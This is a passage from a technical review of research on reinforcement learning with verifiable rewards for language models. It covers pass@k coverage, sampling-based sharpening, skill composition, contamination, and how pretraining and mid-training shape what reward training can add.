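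*Distillation*, or fine-tuning a model on solutions written by a stronger one, had a different effect. A version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B distilled from DeepSeek-R1 did better than its base model at every *k*. The team concluded that distillation can add new patterns of reasoning, while RLVR as then practised stayed within the base model's limits.

The crossing of the curves is solid evidence that this training improved reliability but somewhat reduced coverage. The claim that the base model limits what the trained model can do goes further, and it rests partly on a test of *perplexity*, the exponential of the average −log P per token. The test measured the perplexity of the trained model's outputs under the base model for two AIME problems. It was about as low as for the outputs that the base model itself tends to write. But because perplexity is based on an average, an output can have low perplexity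 and still depend on a choice that the base model hardly ever makes. For example, if the base model gives each token in a 1,000-token derivation a probability of 0.9, and one of those probabilities falls to 0.001, the whole derivation becomes 900 times less likely, yet its perplexity rises only from 1.11 to 1.12.

### Sharpening the base model without training

If reward only makes a model favour outputs that were already likely, it should be possible to get the same effect by changing how the software samples. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, tried this. They raised the probability of each whole output to a power α greater than 1 and rescaled:

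P_α(*y* | *x*) = P(*y* | *x*)^α / Z

This *power distribution* makes likely outputs more likely and unlikely ones rarer. It uses no reward, training data or answer checker.

Sampling from the power distribution also differs from the common practice of lowering the temperature, which sharpens each token's probabilities separately. Suppose a model can open a solution in two ways. Opening A leads to one completion with probability 0.4, and opening B leads to three completions with probability 0.2 each. Ordinary sampling picks B 60% of the time. With α = 2, a lower temperature squares the totals for the two openings, 0.4 and 0.6, so it picks B 69% of the time. The power distribution squares each completion's probability before adding them up, giving 0.16 for A and 0.12 for B, so it picks A 57% of the time. It favours an opening that leads to one likely completion over an opening that leads to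 several less likely ones.

No computer can work out Z for all possible outputs, so Karan and Du used a standard approximation, the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm. The program writes a block of text, picks a random position in it and rewrites everything from there on. It keeps the new version with a probability that depends on how likely the two versions are under the sharpened distribution, corrected for how likely the model was to propose each. After several steps it moves on to the next block. Each answer takes much more computation because of the rewriting.

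On MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, the method came close to GRPO for all three base models tested, two from the Qwen2.5 family and Phi-3.5-mini. It sometimes did better than GRPO on programming problems and GPQA, which were not used in the GRPO training. Its outputs also stayed varied, so accuracy kept rising with more attempts. *Power-SMC* (2026) reached similar accuracy 7 to 40 times faster by generating candidates in parallel. *Sample Where You Struggle* (Guo, Guo and colleagues, 2026) found that the sharpened distribution differs from the base model's mainly at a few clusters of positions where the next token is uncertain, and saved time by rewriting only at those positions.

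*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) ran Karan and Du's sampler on other models and got much weaker results. On MATH-500, the sampler raised the accuracy of Qwen3-4B-Base from 71.1% to 73.5%, while GRPO training raised it to 84.4%. Across Qwen3-4B-Base, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.2-3B, the sampler recovered 18% to 27% of the gain from reinforcement learning. On AIME, it brought no consistent gain. The long outputs seem to have caused problems. The share of AIME outputs without a final answer rose from 12.2% to 22.4%, and more outputs ended in repetition.

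The two studies may both be right, because they used different models and a sampler can match a weakly trained model more easily than a strongly trained one. Karan and Du showed that a base model can reason better than ordinary sampling suggests. But the sampler tends to select likely derivations whether or not they are correct, so it should work best where the model's most likely derivations are already sound, which is much more probable on MATH500 than on AIME.

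### Formatting, and something more

Some of what counts as a reasoning gain is only better presentation. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) studied models' internal vectors during training using a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that rewrites each vector as a combination of a few "features", chosen here from a dictionary of 12,288. Many features correspond to something recognisable, such as a line break. They trained a single autoencoder on vectors from the base model and all the later checkpoints, so that each feature kept its meaning throughout.

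In a short GRPO run on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, only about ten features changed much. Features for arithmetic operators, mathematical notation and breaks between steps grew stronger, while those for the objects and units in the problem grew weaker. Accuracy rose from 5.0% to 17.5% when a correct answer also had to be in the required format, but only from 27.5% to 30.8% when any correct final answer counted. Most of the measured gain in this run therefore came from putting answers in the required format. Adding the strengthened features to the base model's vectors, with no training, raised accuracy under the format requirement to 19.2%.

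Longer training produced a larger gain. After another 2,000 steps at a constant learning rate, accuracy had risen from 30.0% to 40.8% when answers in any format were counted. The trained model needed a small set of features for arithmetic. Removing them cut its GSM8K accuracy from 35.8% to 24.2%, but forcing them on in the base model recovered only a small part of the gain from training. These features stayed active throughout a derivation in the trained model but faded in the base model.

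Du and colleagues tested whether reward had made any problems newly solvable for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. They found 29 GSM8K problems that the trained model got right and the base model got wrong on a single run that always took the most probable token. When they sampled the base model 64 times on each problem, it solved 78% of them within 8 attempts and all 29 within 64. This clearly shows improved reliability, but it is not a hard test of the limits of reward, because the problems are school arithmetic and the base model already solved them in 23.5% of attempts on average.

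Prompting results also hint that difficulty matters. With a few worked examples in the prompt, the base model's score on GSM8K rose from 39.6% to 74.8%, almost level with the trained model's 76.0%. On MATH-500, which is harder, its score rose from 36.0% to 45.2%, while the trained model scored 61.4%. Examples in the prompt do not change the weights, so the base model already had the ability behind nearly all of the gain on GSM8K. On MATH-500, the examples accounted for only about a third of the gain.

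### A few decisions

Zhang and colleagues asked which of the trained model's choices produce the gain. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base directly with GRPO and tested it on 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025, after removing duplicates of the 2022 and 2023 problems from the training set. Accuracy rose from 10.0% to 19.3%. They then ran both models on the same text. When both had the same most probable next token, the base model sampled the token as usual. Otherwise, the program inserted the trained model's choice.

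The trained model supplied only about 4% of the tokens, yet accuracy reached 18.4%, recovering 90.5% of the gain. Each edit also affected the text after it, because the base model continued from there. The base model's outputs grew from about 3,200 tokens to 6,200.

Every mixed output began with the same edit, "Alright", which is the trained model's usual opening. Forcing the base model to start with that word, with no other help, raised its accuracy to 13.2%, recovering 35% of the gain. The word seems unlikely to add any mathematical knowledge. More plausibly, it steers the base model towards the kind of long, deliberate text it could already write.

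The later edits added another 5.2 points, and they were hard to imitate. The trained model often wrote "Wait" before checking a step, but when the team wrote rules to insert the word at likely places, accuracy fell to 4.5%. Inserting the base model's most probable token at the points of disagreement helped only slightly. In the successful outputs the team examined, three quarters of the edits changed ordinary words, and only about 2% were openings or pauses such as "Wait".

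Zhang and colleagues summarise *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (Venhoff et al., 2025) as arguing that base models already have behaviours such as checking and backtracking, and that reasoning models mainly learn when to use them. The failure of the fixed rules fits this view well, since the same word can help in one place and interrupt sound reasoning in another. But that failure doesn't settle the matter, because most of the useful edits were not recognisable acts of checking. Zhang and colleagues suggest testing the view more directly by keeping only the trained model's reflective edits and comparing them with a rule that is applied equally often.

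A larger run of the same experiment measured coverage on the 120 problems:

| Attempts per problem | Base model | Trained model | Base model with about 4% of tokens from the trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.3% | 19.8% | 19.0% |
| 16 | 31.0% | 39.4% | 41.7% |
| 64 | 43.3% | 51.9% | 54.7% |
| 256 | 61.6% | 61.4% | 67.5% |

The base model catches up with the trained model at 256 attempts, as in Yue and colleagues' experiments. The mixture does better than both, but only its lead over the trained model is statistically significant. So the trained model's good decisions can be useful without its narrower range of outputs, and low coverage in a trained model is weak evidence that it learned nothing of value. The mixture's success does not show that reward created solutions that the base model could not reach. The team also graded only final answers, so some problems may have been solved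 by lucky guesses at 256 attempts.

### When no sample is correct

The main theoretical reason to expect a limit on the ability reinforcement learning can add is that a group of outputs that all fail gives GRPO no training signal. On this argument, a model cannot learn from reward to solve a problem it never solves in training.

Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, designed a method around this gap. They sampled each problem 256 times to find the edge of what a model could solve. They picked ten problems just inside that edge and ten just outside it, had a stronger model write solutions, and fine-tuned on those before applying GRPO. Across five models from the Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek families, three rounds of this raised average pass@256 on AIME and MATH500 by 9.8 points over the base models. Ordinary RLVR lowered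 it by 0.5 points. The result fits the argument, since a small amount of outside help made hard problems usable for training, but that help also means the wider coverage can't be attributed to reward alone.

The argument is correct for a single problem, but a model trains on many problems with the same weights. An update that makes one derivation more likely also changes the probabilities of other derivations that use similar steps. Suppose a model gets one kind of step right 30% of the time. It solves a problem with ten such steps about six times in a million, so if it generates outputs in groups of 64, only about one group in 2,600 contains a correct solution. But it solves two-step problems 9% of the time, so nearly every group contains a correct solution. If training on the two-step problems raises its success rate on each step to 90%, it will solve the ten-step problem 35% of the time,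 even if it had never sampled a correct solution to that problem before.

Real steps are neither identical nor independent, but the example shows that the argument applies at the start of training, when it correctly identifies the problems the model can't learn from. The model may be able to solve those problems after learning from easier ones. A curriculum can keep extending the range of problems the model can learn from, as long as the model gets at least a few successes at each new level of difficulty. The training objective affects how many successes are needed. In the maze experiments described earlier, TailRL learned from starting points where GRPO failed.

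Because problems share the same weights, training on some can also make the model worse at others. Yue and colleagues found that more problems had a success rate of zero after training, including some that the base model could sometimes solve. A group of attempts with no successes has no effect of its own, so the likely cause is training on other problems, which made the model favour some approaches and abandon others. Whether coverage grows or shrinks depends on whether sharing weights helps more than it harms, and that could change with the mix of problems and the length of training.

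*ProRL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) argues that prolonged reinforcement learning expands the range of problems a model can solve. Cai and colleagues cite it as evidence that longer, carefully controlled training can widen coverage. *ProRL*'s claim contradicts Yue and colleagues' result only if that result is taken to apply to all reinforcement learning, because they left open whether a model trained at larger scale would eventually overtake the base model. Du and colleagues' longer run also suggests that more training brings real gains, but they measured those gains at one attempt per problem, so greater reliability could explain them.

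### New skills from old ones

Experiments on natural mathematics problems always leave some doubt about what the base model had already learned. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, avoided this doubt by inventing functions that transform strings of characters. Suppose *f* reverses a string and *g* doubles each letter. Then *f* turns "abc" into "cba", and applying *g* gives "ccbbaa". They first trained a model to predict the output of individual functions, then used reinforcement learning to reward correct answers on combinations of them.

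In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, a model trained with reinforcement learning learned to apply pairs of functions that it had never seen together. It also improved on combinations of more than two functions, although the reward stage had not included any. The released datasets contain training problems at levels 1 and 2 and test problems at level 8, which suggests a large jump in depth. The skill carried over to a different task, as long as the model already knew that task's basic operations. Training with next-token prediction on the same data produced none of these effects, so exposure to the problems alone can't explain the gains.

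The model already knew *f* and *g* and only had to apply one after the other, and at depth two the base model may well have succeeded now and then. But the chance of success falls quickly with depth. If a model handled each level correctly 10% of the time, it would get eight levels right once in a hundred million attempts, and pass@k would be effectively zero at any practical *k*. Raising that to a useful rate is mathematically still a reweighting, because the original probability was above zero, but it is also a new skill by any ordinary standard. So the fact that reward only reweights the base model's outputs does not rule out new skills.

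Other tasks also give some evidence that reinforcement learning adds ability. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, studied Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target. They represented each solution as a tree of smaller calculations. After training with reward, models solved puzzles with more numbers than they had trained on and used tree shapes they had not seen before. They learned shallow, balanced trees first and continued to struggle with some lopsided trees of the same depth. Pass@k alone would not have shown this difference between tree shapes, because it does not record how the model reached the target.

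*Composition-RL* (2026) tested the idea on ordinary mathematics problems by joining them in pairs, so that solving the second required the answer to the first. On chains of three problems, a model with 4 billion parameters reached 69.4% accuracy after training on these pairs, compared with 40.3% after training on the original problems. For a model with 30 billion parameters, the figures were 78.4% and 58.5%.

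Other experiments failed to produce composition. *OMEGA* (2025) trained models separately on each skill in a pair of mathematical skills, then tested them on problems that needed both. Accuracy was often above 69% on the individual skills, but in almost all cases the models could not combine them. On problems that called for a qualitatively different strategy, accuracy stayed near zero. The training contained no combined problems, so the failure to combine skills does not directly contradict the experiments that did produce composition. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) similarly found that training on individual skills was not always enough for combined tasks, although training on combined tasks also improved the individual skills.

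*Select and Improve* (2026) is harder to reconcile with Yuan and colleagues' findings. Its models already had the individual skills needed to solve chains of small algebra problems, in which each result feeds into the next problem. They were then trained with reinforcement learning on chains of three to five parts. This extended the skill to longer chains when the earlier fine-tuning had included two-part chains, but brought no improvement when it had included no chains. The difference may be that Yuan and colleagues' models could begin with pairs, where occasional success is likely, while these models had to begin with chains of three or more. If they almost never got a whole chain right, they would have received almost no reward to learn from. On that reading, reward can extend a skill well beyond what the base model could do in practice, but only if the model has some early successes.

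## What pretraining must supply for reinforcement learning to work

Reinforcement learning depends on early successes, which have to come from earlier training. Qwen models, from the Chinese company Alibaba, usually become much better at mathematics under RLVR, while Meta's Llama models of similar size often gain little from the same training. The difference is hard to explain because neither company has published its pretraining data, so some researchers have trained their own small models on text they control.

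### Coverage

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, define coverage in a way that depends on the number of attempts. Let D be the distribution of outputs in the training data and P the model. Then

Cov_N = the share of outputs *y*, sampled from D, for which D(*y* | *x*) / P(*y* | *x*) ≥ N

Cov_N is the share of outputs in the data that the model writes at least N times less often than they occur there, so a lower value is better. Suppose half the solutions in the data round 48 up to 50 before adding, and the model writes each of these 1,000 times less often than it occurs. If the model writes the rest about as often as they occur, Cov₁₀₀ is 0.5 and Cov₂₀₀₀ is zero.

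Chen and colleagues prove that coverage determines the success of Best-of-N, which samples N outputs and keeps the highest-scoring one. They do not prove this for GRPO, and say only that some form of coverage is thought to be necessary.

The pretraining loss is a poor guide to coverage because it is an average, and a few very unlikely outputs can dominate it. Suppose one text in 1,000 uses a certain method, and a model trains on 500 texts. There is a 61% chance that none of them uses the method, in which case a model that fits those texts perfectly gives the method a probability of zero. The average of log(D / P) is then infinite, yet Cov_N is only 0.001. In an experiment on a graph puzzle, this average kept improving during training while coverage sometimes got worse, and coverage was the better predictor of pass@N at large N. *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) reports that Kang and colleagues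 found that higher accuracy in fine-tuned models before reinforcement learning sometimes led to lower accuracy after it, and that pass@k at large *k* predicted the outcome better.

The theory also shows that next-token training tends to produce good coverage of whatever the text contains. This result assumes that the text includes good solutions with reasonable probability, and a model cannot get coverage of a method that never appears in the text.

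### Habits that reward can strengthen

*Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (2025) attributes much of the difference in how models improve under reward training to four habits. On the bakery problem, a model could check that 17 bags of 5 make 85 rolls (verification), abandon an approach that isn't working (backtracking), decide to find the total first (subgoal setting), or start from a possible answer and work towards the given numbers (backward chaining). Models that rarely showed these habits at the start improved less under the same training. A small amount of fine-tuning on examples of the habits led to large gains in later reward training. Because this was an intervention, it is better evidence that the habits matter than a comparison between Qwen and Llama, which differ in many other ways.

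*OctoThinker* (2025) describes a larger intervention that used mid-training to prepare Llama for reinforcement learning. In the first stage, the model improved at mathematics while the learning rate stayed constant. In the second, the team lowered the learning rate and trained several branches on different mixes of text to give each a different style of reasoning. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (Zhang, Neubig and Yue, 2025) reports that Llama models prepared this way performed about as well after reinforcement learning as stronger Qwen models. Llama's architecture had not changed, so its original weak response to reinforcement learning probably came from its training text.

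### Random rewards and memorised tests

Rulin Shao and colleagues found in 2025 that Qwen2.5-Math could improve substantially even with random or incorrect rewards, according to *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026). *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reproduced the effect. One run gave each output a reward of 1 or 0 with equal probability, and another rewarded outputs that matched a common wrong answer. Both reward schemes raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, but they did little for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct or made it worse.

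Part of the apparent gain came from the prompt. Qwen's chat template, a standard wrapper around the question, sharply lowered the base model's score. Without it, the base model scored about as well as the trained models did at the end of training.

Wu and colleagues attribute the remaining effect to *contamination*, the presence of test problems in the pretraining text. When they gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it reproduced the rest word for word for 54.6% of them and correctly answered 53.6% of these incomplete problems. The figures for Llama-3.1-8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. On LiveMathBench, a newer test, the Qwen model completed none of the problems and answered 2% correctly.

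The researchers then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on randomly generated sums that could not have been in its training data. Rewarding correct answers steadily improved the model, beyond their estimate of the base model's limit. Random rewards made training unstable and brought no reliable gain, and rewarding wrong answers quickly damaged the model. This is strong evidence that Qwen had memorised many MATH-500 problems, but weaker evidence that memorisation explains the whole effect of random rewards, because long sums also require different skills from competition problems.

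In theory, a reward unrelated to the output should have no effect on average, for the same reason that subtracting a baseline leaves the expected gradient unchanged. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) attributes the effect of random rewards to GRPO's clipping. With clipping, training on random rewards mainly changes how widely the model spreads its probability over different outputs. The team believes that the problems it used for training were not in Qwen's data. The clipping and memorisation explanations could both be right. If training makes a model produce the outputs it already favours more often, accuracy will rise wherever those outputs are correct, as memorised solutions usually are.

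Contamination also casts some doubt on Karan and Du's finding that sampling alone could nearly match GRPO on MATH500, because two of their three models were from the Qwen2.5 family and their sampler selects likely outputs, which include memorised solutions. Yue and colleagues' results on Minerva are less likely to be affected, since Qwen2.5-7B completed only one of the 272 Minerva problems when given 60% of each.

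### Reward favours one format

In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025) pretrained models with 150 million and 1 billion parameters on open mathematical text, so they knew what data the models had seen. They added worked problems from up to three collections with recognisable formats. TinyGSM and OpenMathInstruct1 give solutions as code, in different styles, and OpenMathInstruct2 gives them in ordinary language. Zhao and colleagues then trained the models to answer GSM8K questions, mostly with PPO.

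The models quickly settled on a single format. A 150-million-parameter model pretrained on all three collections switched to TinyGSM's code within one pass through the questions, and its accuracy rose most during the switch. The final format was usually the one in which the base model was most accurate, even if another was more common. One base model wrote 62% of its solutions in OpenMathInstruct1's style and 28% in TinyGSM's, but ended up using TinyGSM's.

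This pattern had exceptions. When the team doubled the amount of OpenMathInstruct1 in pretraining, the base model used the formats in similar proportions, but reward training shifted it to the OpenMathInstruct1 format, even though its TinyGSM solutions were more accurate. Its final accuracy was lower than the first model's. The outcome also depended on model size. A 1-billion-parameter model pretrained on all three collections came to answer mostly in ordinary language, its rarest format at the start.

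A change of format does not explain all the gains, because a model pretrained on TinyGSM alone had no other format to switch to and still improved. Reward training on the easier GSM8K questions also improved the 1-billion-parameter models' accuracy on MATH-500, from 33.4% to 43.8% with all three collections in pretraining and from 4.8% to 9.6% with only TinyGSM. The gain in percentage points was about twice as large when the pretraining text had included problems like those in the test.

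### Choosing between strategies

Settling on one method would be harmful if different problems needed different methods. *Select and Improve* studied such a case, with supervised fine-tuning standing in for pretraining. The fine-tuning taught Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct a form of arithmetic with only 11 numbers, written in unfamiliar symbols, in which counting returns to 0 after 10. In "evaluation" problems, the model applies a series of steps to a known number. In "inversion" problems, it knows the result and must find the starting number.

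The fine-tuning data contained two strategies. Forward reasoning follows the steps in order, which suits evaluation. Backward reasoning undoes them from the end, which suits inversion. Either can solve both kinds of problem, but using the wrong one means setting up and solving an equation. The team fine-tuned separate models on forward solutions, backward solutions and an equal mix, using problems with two to five steps. They then applied GRPO on problems with six to nine steps and tested the models on new problems of that length:

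| Strategies in fine-tuning | Evaluation, before and after GRPO | Inversion, before and after GRPO | All problems, before and after GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward only | 97.1% → 99.3% | 10.7% → 11.0% | 57.0% → 58.3% |
| Backward only | 11.9% → 11.6% | 38.9% → 96.0% | 24.5% → 50.8% |
| Both | 64.3% → 97.1% | 27.1% → 94.1% | 47.0% → 95.7% |

The model that had seen both strategies learned within about 40 training steps to match each problem with the right one, whereas Zhao and colleagues' models settled on a single approach. Neither of the other models developed the strategy it was missing, and the team saw no new patterns of reasoning in any of its runs.

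*Select and Improve* concludes that choosing between strategies contributed more than improving them, and a rough calculation from the table supports this. A model that always chose the right strategy but used it no better than before would score about 68%, while a model with the improved strategies that chose between them at random would score about 54%. The mixed model went from 47% to almost 96%, which suggests that much of its gain depended on combining better choices with improved strategies.

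Improvement also required harder problems. After GRPO training on problems with two to five steps, the forward and backward models got slightly worse at the longer ones, while the mixed model reached 60%.

### Problems at the edge of competence

Zhang, Neubig and Yue controlled pretraining, mid-training and reinforcement learning together. A program generates each problem from a graph of quantities, some of which are calculated from others by basic arithmetic, and turns the graph into a story about zoo animals, schools or film festivals. The number of operations sets the difficulty. The program can check every step, and a solution counts only if all the steps and the final answer are right, which rules out lucky guesses.

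They pretrained a model with 100 million parameters on 10 billion tokens of these problems, each with 2 to 10 operations. Within 128 attempts, the model could solve nearly all problems of that length, some with 11 to 14 operations, and almost none with 15 to 20. They then trained it with GRPO on about 200,000 samples from one of four difficulty ranges.

On the shorter problems, reward training raised single-attempt accuracy but never pass@128. On the longer ones, training on problems with 11 to 14 operations raised pass@128 by up to 42 points. This training also helped on problems with 15 to 20 operations, which the model had not seen at any stage. Training on the easiest or hardest range produced little improvement. Zhang, Neubig and Yue conclude that reward training adds ability only when pretraining leaves room for improvement and the training problems lie at the "edge of competence",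 where the model usually fails but sometimes succeeds.

The gain from reward training also depended on the pretraining text. When the longest pretraining problems made up about 20% of that text, reward training raised pass@128 on problems with 15 to 20 operations by more than 22 points. With a larger share, the base model started out better and reward training added less.

Another experiment tested whether a skill carries over to a new kind of story. The pretraining text included one kind of story with up to 20 operations and another with only 2. Reward training then used both kinds at every length. When the second kind made up 0.1% of the pretraining text or less, the model failed to learn longer problems of that kind. At 1%, it could learn them up to 20 operations, and pass@128 rose by up to 60 points. Correct solutions to the longer problems also increasingly had structures unlike those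 from the first kind of story. This fits with *Select and Improve*, since a new arrangement of familiar operations is not a new strategy.

The 1% threshold depends on the setup. Here it amounted to 100 million tokens, which is a lot of practice at two-step problems. When the rarer story appeared at every length, 0.1% was enough for considerable transfer, even without reward training on that story.

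Zhang, Neubig and Yue divided a fixed amount of computation between mid-training and reinforcement learning with GRPO. Each token sampled for GRPO took as much computation as 5/3 tokens of mid-training, because GRPO must also generate the text and compare it with a reference model. Using a fifth of the computation for reinforcement learning gave the best single-attempt accuracy on problems with 11 to 14 operations. Using four fifths worked better on the longest problems, where a combination beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8 points. With more total computation, however, reinforcement learning alone achieved the highest pass@128 on the longest problems. In this setting, mid-training seems to have done more to save computation than to determine what the model could eventually learn.

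### Predicting the effect of reward

Qu proposes two measurements for predicting how reward will affect a base model. *Full-solution support* is how readily the model produces complete correct solutions, which Qu estimates with pass@k at large *k*. *Primitive coverage* is how reliably the model carries out each step when told exactly what to do. If both are high, reward should mainly improve reliability. If the model knows the steps but rarely combines them correctly, reward can help only if it sometimes produces a complete correct solution. If the model doesn't know the steps, it probably needs more supervised training first.

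Qu tested this with two operations on five-digit strings. F moves the first digit to the end, and G adds 3 to the first digit, so 12345 becomes 23451 under F and then 53451 under G. Each test problem required two to four operations and included both F and G. Qu fine-tuned three small models in several ways before applying the same GRPO training, with these effects on single-attempt accuracy:

| Fine-tuning before GRPO | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
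|---|---|---|---|
| F only | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| F, then 300 combinations | 0.3% → 17.2% | 0.1% → 23.4% | 0.5% → 39.9% |
| F and G separately | 0% → 0% | 0% → 47.6% | 0% → 0% |
| F and G, then 100 combinations | 6.4% → 45.2% | 54.8% → 97.9% | 4.6% → 31.1% |
| F and G, then 300 combinations | 75.1% → 98.8% | 96.0% → 98.9% | 19.2% → 86.8% |

The models taught F and G separately could perform each one almost perfectly, but none solved any of the 150 test problems in 64 attempts. Reinforcement learning with GRPO then helped only Gemma. Qu later found that Gemma could already solve 6 of 2,000 training problems within 64 attempts before GRPO began. Those few successes were apparently enough for GRPO to work, even though Gemma had none on the test problems.

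The evidence that full-solution support predicts learning is much stronger than the evidence for primitive coverage. Models with near-perfect primitive coverage could still fail to learn. Models taught F and 300 combinations improved with reward even though they almost always failed at G on its own, and they used G correctly inside some combinations. Qu therefore does not claim that primitive coverage improves predictions based on full-solution support.

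### Why pass@k rises in some studies and falls in others

Zhang, Neubig and Yue use their results to reconcile the opposing findings on pass@k. Reward can make a model more reliable on problems the base model already solves within *k* attempts, but it cannot raise pass@k on them. On problems slightly too hard for the base model, pass@k can rise sharply. Yue and colleagues tested models on mathematics and programming, which pretraining covers extensively, while Yuan and colleagues invented functions that were new to every model.

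Qu's experiment shows both patterns in one model. After fine-tuning on F, G and 100 combinations, GRPO raised Qwen3-1.7B's pass@64 from 18.0% to 48.2%. After fine-tuning with 300 combinations, GRPO raised pass@64 from 89.3% to 100%, and single-attempt accuracy rose by more than twice as much as pass@64. Zhao and colleagues' results suggest something similar for ordinary mathematics. Pass@64 on GSM8K fell slightly in a small model. On the much harder AIME, it rose in the larger models, although their single-attempt accuracy barely changed.

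This explains why pass@k sometimes fails to rise, but not why it would fall. Zhang, Neubig and Yue's base model had almost no room to improve on short problems. Yue and colleagues' models had room to improve on Minerva, but training increased the number of problems they never solved. The narrowing seen in *Echo Chamber* is a likely cause, since a model may have been able to solve some problems only in a format it abandoned. When Zhao and colleagues used a stronger penalty for drift, their model kept some of its other formats and its pass@64 stayed stable, while its single-attempt accuracy was about the same.

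### Whether pretraining sets a ceiling

The dependence on earlier training suggests the stronger claim that pretraining sets a ceiling on what a model can do, and reward only brings the model closer to it. Yang's Stanford dissertation, *Continually Self-Improving AI* (2026), treats pretraining as the foundation of capability and argues that the people who create models still limit what the models can do, partly because training relies on a finite supply of human text. One of its proposed remedies is for a model to generate more pretraining text from the human text it already has, which would raise the ceiling.

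If the ceiling means the set of problems a model can solve in a practical number of attempts, the controlled experiments contradict the thesis. Zhang, Neubig and Yue's model learned to solve problems it could almost never solve before, without being given worked solutions to them. The success rate of Qu's Gemma model on the test rose from zero to nearly half.

The thesis that pretraining sets a ceiling on reinforcement learning is better supported if the ceiling means the basic operations and strategies available to a model. In these experiments, no model learned an operation or strategy from reward alone when earlier training had left it out. But a few hundred or a few thousand fine-tuning examples were often enough to supply what was missing, so the limit depended on everything the model had learned before reinforcement learning, not just on pretraining.

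The evidence for even this weaker version comes from small models and short runs. Qu used 150 GRPO updates, and the models in *Select and Improve* trained for 500 to 1,000 steps. *Select and Improve* cites ProRL as a sign that longer training on difficult problems may produce new abilities, so a strategy that never appears in 1,000 steps could still appear in a much longer run.

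## Where pretraining ends and reinforcement learning begins

What reward can add to a model depends on what the model learned before reinforcement learning began, so it matters where we draw the boundary between the two. Usually, pretraining comes first and trains the model on existing text with the token loss, while reinforcement learning comes last and trains it on its own samples with a score. In that sequence, the boundary is the same whether we define it by the *stage* in the schedule, the *source* of the text or the training *signal*.

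Many current methods count as pretraining by one criterion and as reinforcement learning by another. STaR trains a model on reasoning that the model sampled itself, but uses the token loss of pretraining. Distillation applies that loss to another model's text, and Muse Glimmer learned from a larger model's predictions during pretraining.

Other methods reward a model for thinking about ordinary text. *Quiet-STaR* (Zelikman, Harik et al., 2024) had a model write short thoughts between the tokens of web pages. *Reinforcement Pre-Training* (Dong, Dong et al., 2025) rewarded a thought if the model then guessed the next token correctly. *RLP* (Hatamizadeh, Akter et al., 2025) rewarded each thought by how much it raised the log probability of the true next token. *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* (Li, Li et al., 2025) had the model predict a whole sentence and a second model judge it.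 The paper calls this task next-segment reasoning.

In the table, "found" text existed before the training run, and the model in training wrote the "sampled" text.

| Method | Stage | Source of the text | Signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pretraining | First | Found | Likelihood of each token |
| Mid-training | Between pretraining and post-training | Found, often partly written by other models | Likelihood of each token |
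| Supervised fine-tuning on model-written reasoning, as in STaR | Post-training | Sampled, then filtered by final answer | Likelihood of each token |
| Distillation | Usually post-training, sometimes pretraining | Written by another model | Likelihood of each token, or closeness to the other model's probabilities |
| RLVR | Usually last | Sampled | Reward for the output |
| Quiet-STaR | Continued pretraining | Found text, sampled thoughts | Likelihood of each token, plus a reward for each thought |
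| Reinforcement Pre-Training | After pretraining and distillation | Found target, sampled thought and guess | Reward of 1 or 0 |
| RLP | Late pretraining | Found target, sampled thought | Reward equal to the gain in log probability |
| Next-segment reasoning | After pretraining and a short fine-tuning | Found target, sampled thought and sentence | Reward of 1 or 0 from a judge model |

### Stages that move

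Mid-training is still pretraining in its source and signal, but developers set it apart because of its text and purpose. Some call it "continued pretraining" or "annealing". *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* gives a typical size of 100 to 500 billion tokens. Developers use the stage to add science, mathematics and code, and to extend the length of text a model can handle to between 128,000 and 256,000 tokens. They can change the mix of text gradually, as MiMo's developers did when they raised the share of mathematics and code to 70% over three stages.

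*Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) tested whether an advantage from mid-training survives the start of reward training. After the same supervised fine-tuning, a model with mid-training solved 63.2% of SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, and a model without it solved 61.2%. After 20 steps of reward training with GRPO, the model with mid-training solved 63.0% and the other solved 60.4%. The advantage lasted, but a single run of 20 steps can't show whether mid-training increases the gains from longer reward training.

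Reward training can also begin long before pretraining is complete. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) pretrained a model with 1 billion parameters on 50 billion tokens and applied GRPO to versions saved along the way. At 4 billion tokens, reward training raised single-attempt accuracy on GSM8K from about 2% to about 18% in the runs that succeeded, but some runs before 10 billion tokens did not improve at all. By 10 billion tokens, reward training alone worked as well as supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions followed by reward training. The team trained every run until it stopped improving and did not match computation, so the results don't show whether more pretraining would have been a better use of the computation.

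On the harder MATH problems, applying reward directly was less effective than supervised fine-tuning. Adding 10 billion tokens of mathematical and reasoning text to pretraining closed that gap. A model four times larger scored better overall but gained no more from reward than the smaller model did.

Bansal and colleagues also found that direct reward training raised pass@32 on GSM8K, while reward training after supervised fine-tuning lowered it. They blame fine-tuning for the loss of coverage that other researchers attribute to reward training. Fine-tuning can't be the whole explanation, because Yue and colleagues saw coverage shrink in models trained with reward straight from the base model. However, Yue and colleagues used much stronger base models and allowed many more attempts. A model that starts at 2% has a lot of room to improve within 32 attempts.

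### Quiet-STaR

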